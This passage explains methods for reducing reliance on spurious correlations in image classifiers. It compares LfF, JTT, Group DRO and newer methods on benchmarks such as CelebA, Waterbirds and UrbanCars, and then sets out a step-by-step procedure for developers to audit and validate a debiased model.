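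Yang and colleagues also warn against judging a model by worst-group accuracy alone. Across their models, higher worst-group accuracy was associated with lower precision in the worst class, where precision is the share of predictions of a class that are correct. The invented hair-colour classifier calls 1,440 people blond and is right about 85% of them. Suppose a corrected version recognizes 90% of blond men and women but also calls 8% of people who aren't blond "blond". Its worst-group accuracy rises from 30% to 90%, but its precision for "blond" falls to 67%. In a medical test, a similar drop could send many more healthy patients for further examination.

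VB-Mitigator, a software framework by Sarridis and colleagues, covers seven image datasets, from coloured digits to ImageNet-9. Five of its 12 methods use bias labels in training. The researchers recommend reporting both worst-group accuracy and unbiased accuracy, and argue that accuracy on conflicting examples, another common measure, does not extend to several interacting biases. The next table gives worst-group accuracy and, for LfF and JTT, the rank among all 12 methods. MAVias uses pretrained models to tag what each image contains and discourages the classifier from relying on tags irrelevant to the image's class.

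| Dataset | LfF | JTT | MAVias | Group DRO (uses bias labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 58.6% (7th) | 74.7% (6th) | 84.9% | 48.9% |
| Waterbirds | 94.4% (4th) | 90.9% (10th) | 95.9% | 66.4% |
| UrbanCars | 46.9% (10th) | 72.5% (4th) | 80.8% | 20.0% |

Neither LfF nor JTT is consistently better. The results for Group DRO are a reason to treat the ranks with caution. On Waterbirds, Group DRO scored 25 points lower than in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. Sagawa and colleagues had found that it needs early stopping or a strong penalty on large parameters. Sarridis and colleagues took method-specific settings from the original papers but used the same basic training set-up for most methods, with only a weak penalty. The low scores may therefore reflect the set-up more than the method.

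Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, find the same kind of disagreement more widely, with the best methods on one benchmark performing poorly on another. They conclude that some benchmarks do not measure performance meaningfully, and advise developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

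### Comparisons from 2026

Developers often know some of the relevant groups but not all. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, on datasets including GRACE, a registry of patients with acute heart disease. The table shows worst-group accuracy. In the middle row, the test groups combine age and sex.

| Information for selecting the model | ERM | LfF | JTT |
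|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 93.3% | 91.3% | 67.2% |
| Class and age | 91.1% | 39.7% | 86.4% |
| All relevant groups | 93.3% | 87.5% | 90.2% |

JTT did better with some group information than with none, but LfF did much worse. Neither method beat ordinary training in any row. The paper's JTT results without group labels on Waterbirds, CelebA and three other standard datasets match those of Yang and colleagues exactly, so they aren't independent confirmation.

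The researchers' own method, MARLA, keeps the ordinary network and adds a small correction to its class scores. It learns this correction from held-out examples, with more weight on those where the network gives the correct class a low probability. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.1% with class labels only and 90.7% with full group information, and on CelebA 82.8% and 85.0%. Retraining the whole final layer gave only 82.0% on Waterbirds without group labels. Error-based weighting thus seems to depend less on group labels for validation if it can change the classifier only slightly.

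Correction methods still need testing when they use large pretrained models. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tests such methods on UrbanCars using features from CLIP, a vision-language model. Every method that used a language model to name the bias attribute did worse than an uncorrected linear classifier on all four measures. The paper's own method raised accuracy on the worst combination of attributes from 38.7% to 81.2%.

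Even methods outside this family often bring little improvement. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares 13 methods, not including LfF or JTT, with ordinary training on seven datasets. On one dataset, only two methods improved the worst-group result, by at most 0.13 points.

### A procedure for developers

None of these papers gives a complete procedure. The steps below are inferences from their results, except for the advice from Bell and colleagues in the first step.

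1. **Check the assumptions.** Write down which bias you suspect, why the classifier should not use it, and why you trust the labels. Then look for the most similar benchmark, as Bell and colleagues advise, and see whether the method improved on ordinary training there.
2. **Train two baselines.** One is an ordinary model and the other is the same model with its final layer retrained on balanced classes. Train each several times from different starting points.
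3. **Inspect the weights.** Look at about 100 of the training examples with the highest weights and 100 random ones. Sort them by hand into bias-conflicting, mislabelled and other. If wrong labels outnumber conflicting examples among the high weights, correct the labels before trying to debias the model.
4. **Collect an audit sample.** Draw examples at random within each class, and record the suspected bias attribute and one or two others. For personal attributes such as gender, this may require consent.
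5. **Separate tuning from testing.** Use one part of the sample to choose settings and keep the rest for a single final comparison with both baselines.

The sample size depends on the rarest group. With 100 examples from a group and a true accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. To find 100 blond men in CelebA, annotators would have to look at about 11,700 random photographs, or about 1,800 if they looked only at photographs already labelled blond.

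Reusing the tuning examples for the final test would exaggerate the result. Suppose 16 settings all produce models with a true accuracy of 80% on a group. If the models' errors were independent, the best model would score about 87% on 100 examples by luck alone. In practice the models share many errors, so the exaggeration is smaller.

For the final comparison, one can run the models on the same examples and count where they differ. If the debiased model corrects 20 of a baseline's errors among 100 examples and makes 8 new ones, accuracy rises by 12 points, with a standard error of about 5 points.

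Any of the following results is a reason to reject the debiased model:

- Its gain on the worst group, compared with the class-balanced baseline, is within the margin of error.
- It loses more accuracy on another group, or more precision, than the application can tolerate.
- The equalized odds gap widens in an application that requires similar error rates.
- The gain disappears in some training runs. LfF's worst-group accuracy on CheXpert, for example, had a standard deviation of 9.8 points in Yang and colleagues' tests.
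- Groups defined by a second attribute do worse than before, which suggests that the model has switched to another shortcut.
- People checking the audit sample often disagree with the recorded labels, since the measured accuracy is then unreliable too.

If an audit sample is impossible to collect, the class-balanced baseline is the safer choice, given its results in Yang and colleagues' comparison.
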